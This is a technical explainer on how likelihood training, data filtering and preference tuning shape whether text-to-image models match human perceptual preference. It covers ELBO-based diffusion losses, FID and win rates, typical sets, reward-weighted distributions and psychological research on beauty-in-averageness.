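# Does likelihood training alone make image models match human perceptual preference?

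## How image models are trained, and what it means to match human preference

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers usually build one in two broad steps. First, they train the network on a very large collection of captioned pictures, adjusting it to give those pictures a higher probability. This is likelihood training, and it produces a base model. Many developers then do preference tuning, which trains the model further on records of which images people liked better, or on the scores of a reward model, a network that predicts such choices. People often like the images that the finished models produce, but it is not obvious how much likelihood training contributes to this.

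A direct way to test whether likelihood training alone is enough is to give the same prompt to a base model and a preference-tuned copy, then ask people which image they prefer. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, using two sizes of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tuned each with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. They then collected votes on 128 prompts, with roughly three voters for each prompt and comparison. The voters preferred the tuned copies for both prompt following and general quality. The tuning took only 4,000 training iterations for the smaller model and 2,000 for the larger.

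So likelihood training had left room for improvement, and a fairly small intervention was enough to achieve some of it. The vote does not show how closely the base models already matched human preference. To interpret it correctly, we need to know what likelihood training optimises, what the voters were judging, and what had gone into the base models beforehand.

### What likelihood training does

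To a computer, a picture is a long list of whole numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, each between 0 and 255. A generative model spreads probability over all possible lists, and the likelihood of a picture is the share that falls to it. These shares are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms. Training by maximum likelihood means choosing the network's adjustable weights, $\theta$, so that the average log-likelihood of the $N$ training pictures is as high as possible:

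$$\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_n)$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) equivalently describes maximum likelihood as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. A model therefore scores best when it produces pictures in the same proportions as the training collection, including dull and badly lit ones, because the formula has no term for what viewers prefer.

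The customary unit is bits per dimension. As Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, explain, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 equals the average number of bits it takes to compress a picture without loss, using a code built from the model. Dividing by the number of values in the picture, $D$, gives

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p_\theta(x)$$

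and lower is better. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 values scores 8, which is no compression at all. One that always gives the correct value a probability of one in eight scores 3, and would shrink the 32-by-32 image from 24,576 bits to 9,216. There is a wrinkle for models that treat pixel values as continuous, because their probability density can grow without limit at the whole numbers. The usual remedy is to add a little uniform random noise to every value. Theis and colleagues show that the resulting average never overstates the log-likelihood of the matching model on the original whole numbers.

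Autoregressive models can compute the likelihood exactly. They cut a picture into a sequence of tokens (single pixel values, or codes that stand for small patches) and predict each token from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. The probability of the whole picture is the product of those predictions:

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{D}p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

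The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so raising the likelihood and getting better at predicting the next token are the same thing.

Most of the text-to-image systems discussed here are instead diffusion models, or the closely related flow models, which learn to remove noise. Each training step blends a picture $x$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, at a randomly chosen noise level. The network receives the blend, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate. To generate a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains.

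It is less clear what this has to do with likelihood. A great many paths lead from noise to the same finished picture, and *Generative Models* (2026) explains that an exact likelihood would require an integral over all of them, which nobody can compute. Training instead raises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that is never larger than the log-likelihood. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that the common diffusion losses are all versions of one formula:

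$$\mathcal{L}_w(x)=\frac{1}{2}\int w(\lambda)\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \hat\epsilon_\theta(z_\lambda;\lambda)-\epsilon\rVert^2\, d\lambda$$

Here $z_\lambda$ is the noisy blend, $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, high for an almost clean picture and low for almost pure noise. The function $w(\lambda)$ sets how much an error counts at each noise level. If $w$ equals 1 everywhere, the loss is the negative ELBO plus a constant, so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on the likelihood.

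Flow models blend the picture $x$ and the noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$, as $t$ goes from 0 (the picture) to 1 (the noise). The network predicts the velocity $\epsilon-x$, the direction from picture to noise, and the loss is again a squared error. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives $(1-t)/t$ as the factor that turns this error into the likelihood bound. The factor is 9 for a blend with 10% noise and one ninth for a blend with 90%. Developers commonly leave it out, so they minimise a loss that is closely related to the likelihood bound but puts less weight on the nearly clean blends.

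Many current systems are also latent models. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion or flow model learns to produce such grids, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. Kingma and Gao note that their analysis also covers latent models, but the likelihood is then that of the compressed grid, not the pixels.

### What people judge when they choose an image

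"Human preference" covers at least three different judgments. Realism is how hard it is for people to tell a generated image from a real one. Aesthetic preference is which images people like better, whether or not they look real. Prompt adherence is how well an image shows what the prompt describes.

Suppose the prompt is "an old man in a red scarf waiting at a bus stop, photograph". One model produces a portrait in golden evening light, with every wrinkle crisp but no scarf. Another produces a flat, slightly dull snapshot of a man in a red scarf. Many people would find the portrait more beautiful, but the same people might say that the snapshot looks more like a photograph and is the only one that follows the prompt. If they are asked only which image is better, they each have to decide for themselves how much the missing scarf matters.

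An image can be beautiful without matching its prompt or looking realistic. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) shows pairs of high-quality images from leading models in which annotators consistently chose the one closer to the prompt. In one pair, the chosen image has two portals and the rejected image has one. The image-model company Black Forest Labs, in *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presented that model as a way past the oversaturated "AI look", a complaint about realism that can apply even to a pretty, colourful picture. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) compares further training of a Stable Diffusion 3.5 model on a reward model's scores with further training on real images, and reports more realistic lighting and more natural colours from the real images. That finding rests on a handful of example pictures, so it illustrates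 the difference but doesn't measure it.

How much any of this matters to a result depends on what the raters were asked. When Esser and colleagues compared their model with rivals, they asked separately which image followed the text more faithfully, which was of higher quality and more pleasing, and which spelled its written words more accurately, but not which could pass for a photograph. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that annotators for ImageReward, a reward model trained on human ratings, scored each image for match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images on overall quality. In another collection of ratings that the paper describes, the ranking put image quality ahead of match with the text. The same images can therefore rank differently depending on the instructions given to raters.

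### Win rates and FID

The usual summary of side-by-side votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people choose one model's image. A win rate of 50% means no preference either way. (Public leaderboards turn many such votes into an Elo score, a rating like those of chess players.)

Esser and colleagues' results show why one win rate is not enough. Their model processes the prompt with three text encoders, networks that turn words into numbers. They switched off the largest, T5, and had raters compare the results with those of the full model. The reduced model's win rate was 50% for aesthetics, 46% for prompt adherence and 38% for text inside the picture. Aesthetics ratings alone would have shown no benefit from T5.

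Small studies also have a wide margin of error. The comparison of base and tuned models used 128 prompts with three votes each, or 384 votes. If every vote were independent, the win rate would have a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points in either direction. Votes on the same prompt are probably not independent, so the true margin is somewhat wider.

Votes are slow and cost money, and for routine work researchers rely on automatic measures. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A classifier network, normally one called Inception, converts every image into a list of numbers that describe its content, its features. The researcher then computes the average feature list for the real images, $\mu_r$, and for the generated images, $\mu_g$, along with the covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$,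 which record how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance is

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In words: the squared distance between the two averages, plus a term that grows as the spread of the generated images departs from the spread of the real ones. Lower is better, and zero means that the averages and covariances match exactly.

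FID measures sets of images and cannot score a single picture. For *ABRA*, a study of how image models improve with size, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 images for each measurement. Because FID covers a whole set, it can detect a lack of variety that side-by-side votes miss. A model that drew the same superb portrait for every prompt asking for a face could keep winning votes, since voters see only one of its pictures at a time, but its FID would be terrible. FID also depends on the network that supplies the features. Esser and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, instead of Inception, so their numbers are not comparable with standard FIDs.

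### The order of training, and two senses of "likelihood alone"

Large projects follow much the same order, though the names of the stages vary. Developers first filter the raw collection. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), for instance, removes small and heavily compressed files, then images rated below 60 by an automatic aesthetics scorer, then images rated below 4.0 by a separate quality scorer.

Pre-training comes next and takes by far the most steps. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 700,000 steps at resolutions of 256 and 512 pixels, followed by 250,000 steps of continued pre-training at up to 2,048 pixels. The team then fine-tuned the model for about 10,000 steps, roughly 1% of the total, on images that it had strictly filtered and partly curated by hand for their looks. *SeFi-Image* (2026) reports a similar stage with around 650,000 images. Fine-tuning of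 this kind ordinarily changes the training images but keeps the same squared-error loss.

Preference tuning comes last. The Qwen team scored generated images with separate reward models for aesthetics, prompt match and portrait quality, and trained the model to raise those scores. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the same sequence at the company Krea, with an extra "midtraining" stage before fine-tuning. Krea also split preference tuning into two stages, training first on pairs of images, some of them judged by its own staff, and then on reward scores.

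This order makes "likelihood training alone" ambiguous. Strictly, it means unfiltered images, exact likelihood weighting in the loss, sampling without guidance (a method that exaggerates the effect of the prompt), and no human ratings at any point. Loosely, it means everything in a usual pipeline before tuning on preference comparisons or reward models. The loose sense includes aesthetic filters and hand-picked fine-tuning sets, since the network still learns from the selected images by likelihood training.

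The two senses differ greatly. Chickering and colleagues pre-trained their models on a public collection of web images and did no fine-tuning or preference tuning, which is about as simple as a modern experiment gets. Even so, they sampled some noise levels more often than others and searched for the best guidance strength for each model and metric. Their models therefore count as trained on likelihood alone only in the loose sense. The same is true of the Qwen model at the end of fine-tuning, after people had gone through its training images by hand.

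The label "base model" needs the same care because its meaning varies. Krea describes Krea 2 Raw, a checkpoint it released in June 2026, as the base version before additional post-training and fine-tuning, and does not recommend it for generating images. In the Qwen report, "Base" is the model that enters preference tuning, apparently after fine-tuning. Esser and colleagues removed images with low predicted aesthetic scores before training at scale, so their voters compared a preference-tuned model with one that had learned from the better-looking part of the collection. A base model in the strict sense, trained without that filtering, would probably have lost by more.

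## What theory says about likelihood and the look of an image

A model with a better likelihood does not necessarily produce better-looking pictures, even when it is trained on unfiltered pictures with exact likelihood weighting. Likelihood training scores a model on the probability it gives to real pictures, while people judge the pictures it produces. A model that fits its data perfectly will also do well on realism, but when the fit is imperfect, likelihood and appearance can be almost unrelated.

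### Good pictures with a poor likelihood, and the reverse

Theis and colleagues give a simple example of a model that produces good images but has a poor likelihood. The model stores a large number of training pictures and returns one at random. Its output looks flawless because every picture is real, but it gives zero probability to anything outside its store, so its log-likelihood on unseen pictures is minus infinity. If it adds Gaussian noise too faint to see each time it returns a picture, the log-likelihood becomes finite but is still very low.

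For the reverse, take an excellent model $p$ and a useless one, $q$, that produces white noise. Combine them so that the good model supplies only one picture in a hundred:

$$m(x)=0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)$$

Now 99% of the output is static. But $q(x)$ cannot be negative, so for any picture

$$\log m(x)\ \ge\ \log p(x)-\log 100$$

The combined model therefore loses at most $\log 100$, or about 4.61 nats (6.64 bits), per image. For a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension.

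Nobody would notice a difference of that size in published results. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025, *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*) list scores on 64-by-64 images that range from 2.99 to 3.81 bits per dimension. They warn that details such as how researchers shrink the images or which estimator they use can shift the score by half a bit or more. That is hundreds of times the change caused by the static.

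Likelihood mostly measures how well a model handles real pictures supplied to it. Suppose the combined model predicts a real photograph one pixel at a time. At the start, static is by far the likelier explanation. After a few pixels of smooth blue sky, static is no longer plausible, and from then on the predictions are practically those of the good model. The likelihood penalty therefore comes only at the beginning. When the combined model generates a picture, however, it has no real pixels to start from, and 99 times out of 100 it starts with static and continues with static. Theis and colleagues make the related point that the combined model would still classify pictures, or fill in their missing parts, about as well as the good model alone.

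Replacing the static with the lookup table makes even a mediocre model produce realistic pictures 99% of the time, and again lowers its log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats.

These models are contrived, and nobody would train one. They prove that likelihood guarantees nothing about how images look, but the two could still be related in models that people actually build. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. That experiment used small image patches, and all the models were trained for likelihood.

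Suppose an ideal observer knows both the real distribution and the model's, and must judge whether a single picture is real or generated. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, gives this observer's success rate as one half plus half the total variation distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance by the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats per picture is small enough to guarantee that the observer is correct at most 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For a 32-by-32 colour image, this is about 0.000009 bits per dimension. A model with a much larger KL divergence could still look convincing to people, but its likelihood would not guarantee this.

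### Why missing pictures cost more than bad ones

The KL divergence that likelihood training minimises is an average over real pictures:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}$$

Here $p$ is the data distribution and $m$ is the model. An ugly picture that never occurs in the data has $p(x)=0$, so its own term in the sum is zero. Giving it probability raises the sum only indirectly, by leaving less for real pictures. A real picture adds a very large term if the model gives it almost no probability.

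Suppose one model puts half its probability on garbage and is otherwise perfect. Every real picture gets half the probability it should, so the loss is one bit per picture. Another model never produces garbage, but it gives one kind of picture, which makes up 1% of the data, probabilities that are $2^{1000}$ times too small. Its average loss is 1% of 1,000 bits, or 10 bits per picture. The second model is much worse by likelihood, but a person who looked at a few dozen samples from each would surely prefer it.

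Theis and colleagues illustrate the same tendency by fitting one round Gaussian to data that fall into separate clumps. Maximum likelihood spreads the Gaussian over all the clumps and the empty space between them. Minimizing either of two other measures of fit, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or maximum mean discrepancy, places it on one clump and leaves out the rest. The results differ because a single Gaussian cannot fit the data. With a flexible enough model and unlimited data, all the measures would give the same answer.

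Because likelihood combines both kinds of failure in one number, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, proposed measuring them separately. Their fidelity score is the share of generated samples that resemble typical real ones, and their diversity score is the share of real samples that the model covers. A side-by-side vote tests almost only fidelity, while likelihood training most strongly encourages diversity. This mismatch may be one reason why likelihood and perceptual quality still traded off in 2025, when *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* presented a way to ease the problem on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

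### The most likely pictures are blurs and cartoons

An image generator's ordinary sampler draws images at random, in proportion to the probability the model assigns them. Searching for the single most probable image is a different operation, and it produces strange results.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that aims for high-probability images. Diffusion samplers often add some fresh noise after each denoising step. Their method runs an ordinary sampler from pure noise down to a chosen noise level, then leaves out the fresh noise for the remaining steps to move towards the most probable clean image given the noisy one. This is exact only for Gaussian data and approximate for real images, so they checked it by measuring likelihoods. On CIFAR-10, they compared its output with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and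 no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

The method's output depends on when the switch happens. If a lot of noise remains, the result tends to be a blank image. A switch at moderate noise levels gives an image that looks like a cartoon, and one near the end of denoising gives a blurry picture. The team saw this in models of faces, churches and everyday objects, although the training sets contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent text-to-image model, gave similar results even when every prompt began with "A photo of".

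Ordinary samples from the face model averaged 1.01 bits per dimension, and the most extreme high-density samples averaged −4.01, a gap of about five bits for each of 196,608 values. (The figure can be negative because the model assigns densities to continuous values.) The training objective does not seem to be the cause. Karczewski and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model with exact likelihood weighting and another with a weighting chosen for sample quality, and with both models their sampler found pictures far more likely than ordinary samples.

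The simplest explanation is that plain pictures are easy to compress. A high likelihood corresponds to a short code, and a blurred face takes fewer bits to describe than one with visible pores and separate hairs. To test this, the team measured the likelihood of 192 portraits from the FFHQ dataset at 256 by 256 pixels, each unblurred and at six strengths of blur, for 1,344 images in all. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further. They then estimated each image's information content from its file size as a PNG, a lossless format. The correlation between likelihood and information content was 97%, with smaller files getting higher likelihoods.

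That correlation probably overstates the relationship among ordinary photographs, because six in every seven of the images were artificially blurred, and blur changes both quantities. But the direction of the correlation is hard to dispute. A developer who generated a hundred pictures and kept the one with the highest likelihood would tend to keep the plainest, so a model's own likelihood is a poor substitute for a reward model.

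### Typical sets

An ordinary sampler never returns these very likely pictures because there are too few of them. The same thing happens if we toss a coin 1,000 times and it lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable sequence is all heads, which is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails. But there are more than $10^{290}$ sequences with 600 heads and 400 tails, so we will see something close to 600 heads and never see 1,000.

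Information theorists describe the sequences that do turn up as the typical set. For $N$ independent draws, each with entropy $H$ (the average number of bits per draw), a sequence belongs to the typical set if

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_N)-H\right|<\delta$$

for some small tolerance $\delta$. As $N$ grows, the chance that a random sequence falls in this set approaches 1. The all-heads sequence is outside it, because its probability is too high.

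Real photographs vary widely in probability, which makes it hard to define realistic pictures as those whose probability is neither too high nor too low. Guth and colleagues trained a network to output the log-probability of a picture directly, and applied it to 50,000 greyscale test photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. The densities did not cluster around one value, and the highest was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest. Photographs of a small object on a blank background had some of the highest densities, and photographs full of dense texture had some of the lowest. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 pictures gave almost the same values, so the result does not depend on one particular training set.

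Textured photographs still turn up despite this ratio because the low-density region is larger by almost exactly the factor needed to compensate. The ratio also doesn't measure quality, since a product photograph on a white background isn't $10^{14{,}000}$ times better than a photograph of a forest.

Typicality has another weakness, which Theis demonstrates with a fair coin. Every sequence of fair tosses has exactly the same probability, so every sequence is typical, including one with no heads at all. People would still suspect a trick. Theis argues that a measure of realism should compare the picture's code length under the model with the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, $K(x)$:

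$$U(x)=-\log_2 P(x)-K(x)$$

A low $U$ means that the image could plausibly have come from $P$. For 1,000 fair coin tosses, the first term is always 1,000 bits. A random-looking sequence has no program much shorter than itself, so its $U$ is near zero. A sequence of 1,000 tails has a very short program, so its $U$ is close to 1,000, which indicates that it probably didn't come from fair tosses. A blank image also has a high $U$, even though its probability under the model is high.

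Nobody can compute $K(x)$ in general, but rough approximations exist. Theis cites Serrà and colleagues, who replaced it with the size of a losslessly compressed file and got much better at detecting images from outside the training distribution. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) uses the full definition to study image compression, on the grounds that images that pass every computable test will also look realistic to a human observer. All of this work concerns realism, so a dull but genuine snapshot would also pass, and no version of $U$ includes a term for whether people like the image.

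### "Most likely" depends on the coordinates

For models that treat pixel values as continuous, "the most likely image" also depends on how those values are represented. These models assign each image a probability density, which is probability per unit, and changing the representation can change which image has the highest density. Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution with density $e^{-x}$ for positive $x$, which is highest near zero. If we record $y=e^{-x}$ instead of $x$, the same data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every value in that range has the same density.

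The same thing can happen with pictures. Let $x$ be the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose a file stores $y=x^2$. The screen takes the square root before showing the picture, so viewers see no difference. The density, however, is multiplied by $1/(2x)$ for every value in the picture. A uniformly dark picture, with every value at 0.1, gains a factor of 9 per value relative to a uniformly bright one at 0.9, which over 3,072 values is roughly $10^{2{,}900}$. A change of file format could therefore reverse a ranking by density without changing how the pictures look.

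Sampling does not have this problem, because the model produces the same pictures in the same proportions whatever scale the file uses. Likelihood training is also unaffected, at least for reversible changes of scale, because the extra factor multiplies both $p(x)$ and $m(x)$ and cancels in the KL divergence. Models that assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values also avoid the problem, since relabelling the 256 levels does not change their probabilities.

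Latent models measure density in the autoencoder's compressed grid, which uses different coordinates from pixels. Karczewski and colleagues found cartoons and blur in both, so their result does not come only from measuring in pixels. But there is no neutral scale for calling a picture "the most likely", which matters below, where psychologists link likelihood with liking.

### What a perfect fit would produce

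Even without these difficulties, a model that matched its training distribution exactly would produce dull pictures as often as they appear in the training data. In a blind vote against randomly chosen training pictures, it would win 50% of the time, and further likelihood training could not raise that rate.

Matching people's preferences means changing the proportions. Let $r(x)$ be a reward, a number that says how much people like picture $x$. A standard way to set the goal of preference tuning is to look for a distribution $q$ with a high average reward that does not stray too far from the base model $p$:

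$$\max_q\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The solution is

$$q^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $q^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is at its best, zero, when $q=q^*$.

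A collection might be 90% dull snapshots with a reward of 0, 9% competent pictures with a reward of 1, and 1% striking pictures with a reward of 3. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $0.90\times e^0=0.900$, $0.09\times e^1=0.245$ and $0.01\times e^3=0.201$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.346, gives the new shares.

| Kind of picture | Reward | Share under a perfect fit | Preference-weighted share, β = 1 | Preference-weighted share, β = 0.5 |
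|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 90% | 66.9% | 16.1% |
| Competent | 1 | 9% | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| Striking | 3 | 1% | 14.9% | 72.0% |

At $\beta=1$, striking pictures become about fifteen times as common and the average reward rises from 0.12 to 0.63. If voters always choose the picture with the higher reward and pick at random when the rewards are equal, they prefer the preference-weighted model to the perfect fit 62% of the time. Halving $\beta$ raises this to 90%.

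All of this hardly affects the likelihood. At $\beta=0.5$, the preference-weighted model loses 2.1 bits per picture on the original data, or 0.0007 bits per dimension for a 32-by-32 colour image. That is about a third of the most a model can lose by producing static 99% of the time. Real preference tuning is less exact than this and may reduce the likelihood more. Still, the example shows that two models can have almost the same validation loss even when people would choose one over the other nine times out of ten.

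In this formula, the reward only multiplies the base model's probabilities, so no finite reward can bring back a kind of picture that the base model gives zero probability. Later tuning therefore depends on coverage, which likelihood training strongly enforces. But with a finite $\beta$, a perfect fit matches the preference-weighted distribution only if people like all the pictures in the collection equally.

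### The case that people like what is likely

Some psychologists have found that people tend to like things more when they are typical, which is nearly the reverse of the assumption in the example that the best-liked pictures are rare. If the finding held for pictures in general, likelihood training would teach a model a good deal about preference without any ratings.

The classic evidence comes from faces. People usually find a blend of several faces more attractive than the originals, and blends of more faces tend to do better still. An early explanation was that average features are a sign of health in a mate. Ryali and Yu point out in *Beauty-in-averageness and its contextual modulations* that this can't explain why people also prefer typical examples of dogs, birds, fish, cars, watches and dot patterns. A more general explanation, called processing fluency, is that the brain handles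 typical things more easily and people experience that ease as liking.

Ryali and Yu formalize this idea mathematically. They suggest that the brain, like an efficient compression program, uses less energy on things it finds probable, and that a face's attractiveness rises with its log-likelihood. *From likely to likable* (2020) reports that human ratings of attractiveness, trustworthiness, dominance and pleasantness all increased linearly with a face's log-likelihood. Typicality also explained part of the appeal of symmetrical faces.

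If the same rule held for all pictures, the consequences would be striking. Put $r(x)=a\log p(x)$ into the formula for the preference-weighted distribution, with $a$ a positive constant, and it becomes

$$q^*(x)\propto p(x)^{1+a/\beta}$$

This is just the base model with its likely images made more likely and its unlikely ones less likely. A developer could find the images people like best without asking anyone which they prefer.

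But Karczewski and colleagues pushed their models towards likelier pictures and got blurs and cartoons rather than beautiful photographs. The two findings are compatible because the researchers measured likelihood in different coordinates. Ryali and Yu describe a face by 60 numbers that summarise its shape and texture after software has lined up its eyes, mouth and other landmarks. A face can be highly typical on those numbers and still appear in a sharp photograph. Likelihood over pixels, or over an autoencoder's grid, also depends on the background, grain and focus, and is higher for images with less detail. The psychological theory therefore needs someone to choose the right features first, which likelihood training does not do.

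Even with the right features, a model would need more than ordinary sampling to match people's preferences. Suppose the 60 numbers, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, follow a Gaussian distribution, which Ryali and Yu find roughly true of real faces. The average face then has the highest density, around $10^{13}$ times that of a typical individual face. But a randomly drawn face, like a real one, lies about $\sqrt{60}$, or 7.7, standard deviations from that average. A perfectly trained face model would therefore produce ordinary faces, and hardly ever the smooth blend that people prefer. Someone would have to steer the sampler towards high density to get the blend, which is a separate decision from fitting the data.

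The preference for averages also depends on the viewer and the task. Ryali and Yu describe an experiment in which people in the Netherlands and New Zealand rated blends of celebrities' faces above the originals if they didn't recognise the celebrities, and below them if they did. Blends of Asian and white faces also lost appeal when people had to sort faces by race before rating them. Ryali and Yu explain this by supposing that viewers attend to only some features at a time, so a blend that is typical overall can be very unusual on the features that matter for the task. This explanation keeps the link between typicality and liking, but it means that the relevant likelihood changes with the viewer's attention and so can't be captured by a single number for each picture.

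Other researchers doubt that the most attractive faces are average. In *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked 40 white Western European and 40 Chinese men to each rate 1,950 computer-generated women's faces that varied randomly in shape and complexion, then worked out which features raised each man's ratings. The attractive features lay more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average. They also differed between the two groups. For example, the Europeans preferred fuller mouths and the Chinese participants preferred higher nose bridges. Individual taste accounted for about as much of the variation as culture did. The raters were all young men and the faces were all of 25-year-old women, so the result may not apply to other viewers or faces, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that likelier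 faces are more attractive. *Computational modeling of the perceived facial typicality and attractiveness* (Trujillo, 2026) describes modelling work that suggests a possible compromise, in which typical faces may seem attractive because they are close to an ideal face that people hold in memory, which need not be the average one.

For pictures in general, the most useful version of the theory may be one in which typicality explains only part of liking. Brielmann and Dayan (2021), in *Introducing a computational model of aesthetic value*, treat liking as the sum of fluency, which is how easily you process what is in front of you, and learning, which is how much the experience improves your ability to process what you are likely to meet in future. In simulations, a simple version of the model reproduced known effects of repeated exposure, complexity and symmetry on people's judgments.

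On this account, a completely predictable picture is easy to take in but gives the viewer nothing to learn, so a slightly unfamiliar one can be more rewarding. Likelihood training could plausibly help a model make pictures that are easy to take in, since it involves learning what pictures are usually like. But how much a viewer learns from a picture depends on what that viewer has already seen, which a collection of captioned pictures doesn't record.

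## Where human judgment enters before preference tuning

Many human choices shape an image model before preference tuning. People decide what to photograph and which photographs to post. Developers then decide which pictures to keep, which errors matter most during training, how to compress the images and how to sample from the trained model. An attractive picture from a base model therefore doesn't prove that likelihood training alone made the model match human preferences.

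### Choosing the pictures

Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of all the pictures people take, and let $k(x)$ be the chance that picture $x$ ends up in the training collection. A model that fits the collection perfectly learns

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,k(x)$$

This has the same form as the preference-weighted distribution that preference tuning aims for, with $k(x)$ in place of $e^{r(x)/\beta}$. If $k(x)$ were exactly proportional to $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, ordinary likelihood training would give the same result as ideal preference tuning, with no reward model. Even crude selection has part of this effect. In the earlier example of 90% dull, 9% competent and 1% striking pictures, keeping a tenth of the dull ones, half of the competent ones and all of the striking ones changes the shares to 62%, 31% and 7%.

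The first selection happens before any developer is involved. Someone who takes forty photographs of a sunset will probably post only the best one or two, and a developer who collects pictures from the web can't undo this selection. Nobody is rating images for a model at this point, so training on these images still counts as likelihood alone in the strict sense. But people also post receipts, screenshots and photographs of dented cars, so the images on the web are only loosely related to what people enjoy looking at.

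Developers' filters are more deliberate. The best-known is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network from the non-profit LAION that estimates how highly people would rate an image. It learned from people's numerical ratings of pictures, which makes it close to a reward model, but developers use it to select real pictures for training, including for early versions of Stable Diffusion, rather than to score a model's output during tuning. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines a collection of about 1.2 billion images that the predictor selected from the more than five billion in LAION-5B, leaving out roughly four in every five.

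The audit also found that the filter disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and removed images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. A model trained on the filtered images would learn those proportions. Researchers also use the same predictor to evaluate generated images, so a base model trained on images the predictor scored highly will tend to score well, whether or not people agree with the scores.

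For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues removed sexually explicit images, images with low predicted aesthetic scores, and near-duplicates. They removed near-duplicates to stop the model from reproducing its training images, but this may also discard some evidence of what people like. Websites copy a photograph partly because people like it, and one copied by a thousand websites counts a thousand times in the raw collection but only about once after deduplication.

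Captions also involve judgment about what in a picture is worth mentioning. Esser and colleagues note that captions written by people tend to name the main subject and leave out the background or composition. They therefore used CogVLM, a model that describes images, to write new captions, and trained on an even mix of old and new. This improved prompt adherence without anyone having to compare generated images. They tested two smaller models, each trained for 250,000 steps, on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions appear. The model trained on the mix scored 50% overall, compared with 43% for the one trained on the original captions. It placed objects correctly 18% of the time, versus 6.5% for the other, but did slightly worse on colours.

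### Deciding which errors count

The loss function offers cleaner evidence because researchers can change it while keeping everything else the same. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) trained a model on CIFAR-10 with the true likelihood bound and again with a simplified loss, which drops the bound's weighting factors and counts squared errors equally at all 1,000 noise levels.

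| Training loss | Bits per dimension, at most | FID |
|---|---|---|
| True likelihood bound | 3.70 | 13.51 |
| Simplified loss | 3.75 | 3.17 |

The simplified loss made the likelihood bound slightly worse, by 0.05 bits per dimension (about 154 bits per image), but cut FID by three quarters. FID does not measure human preference directly, but a change this large is hard to dismiss when only the loss weighting changed.

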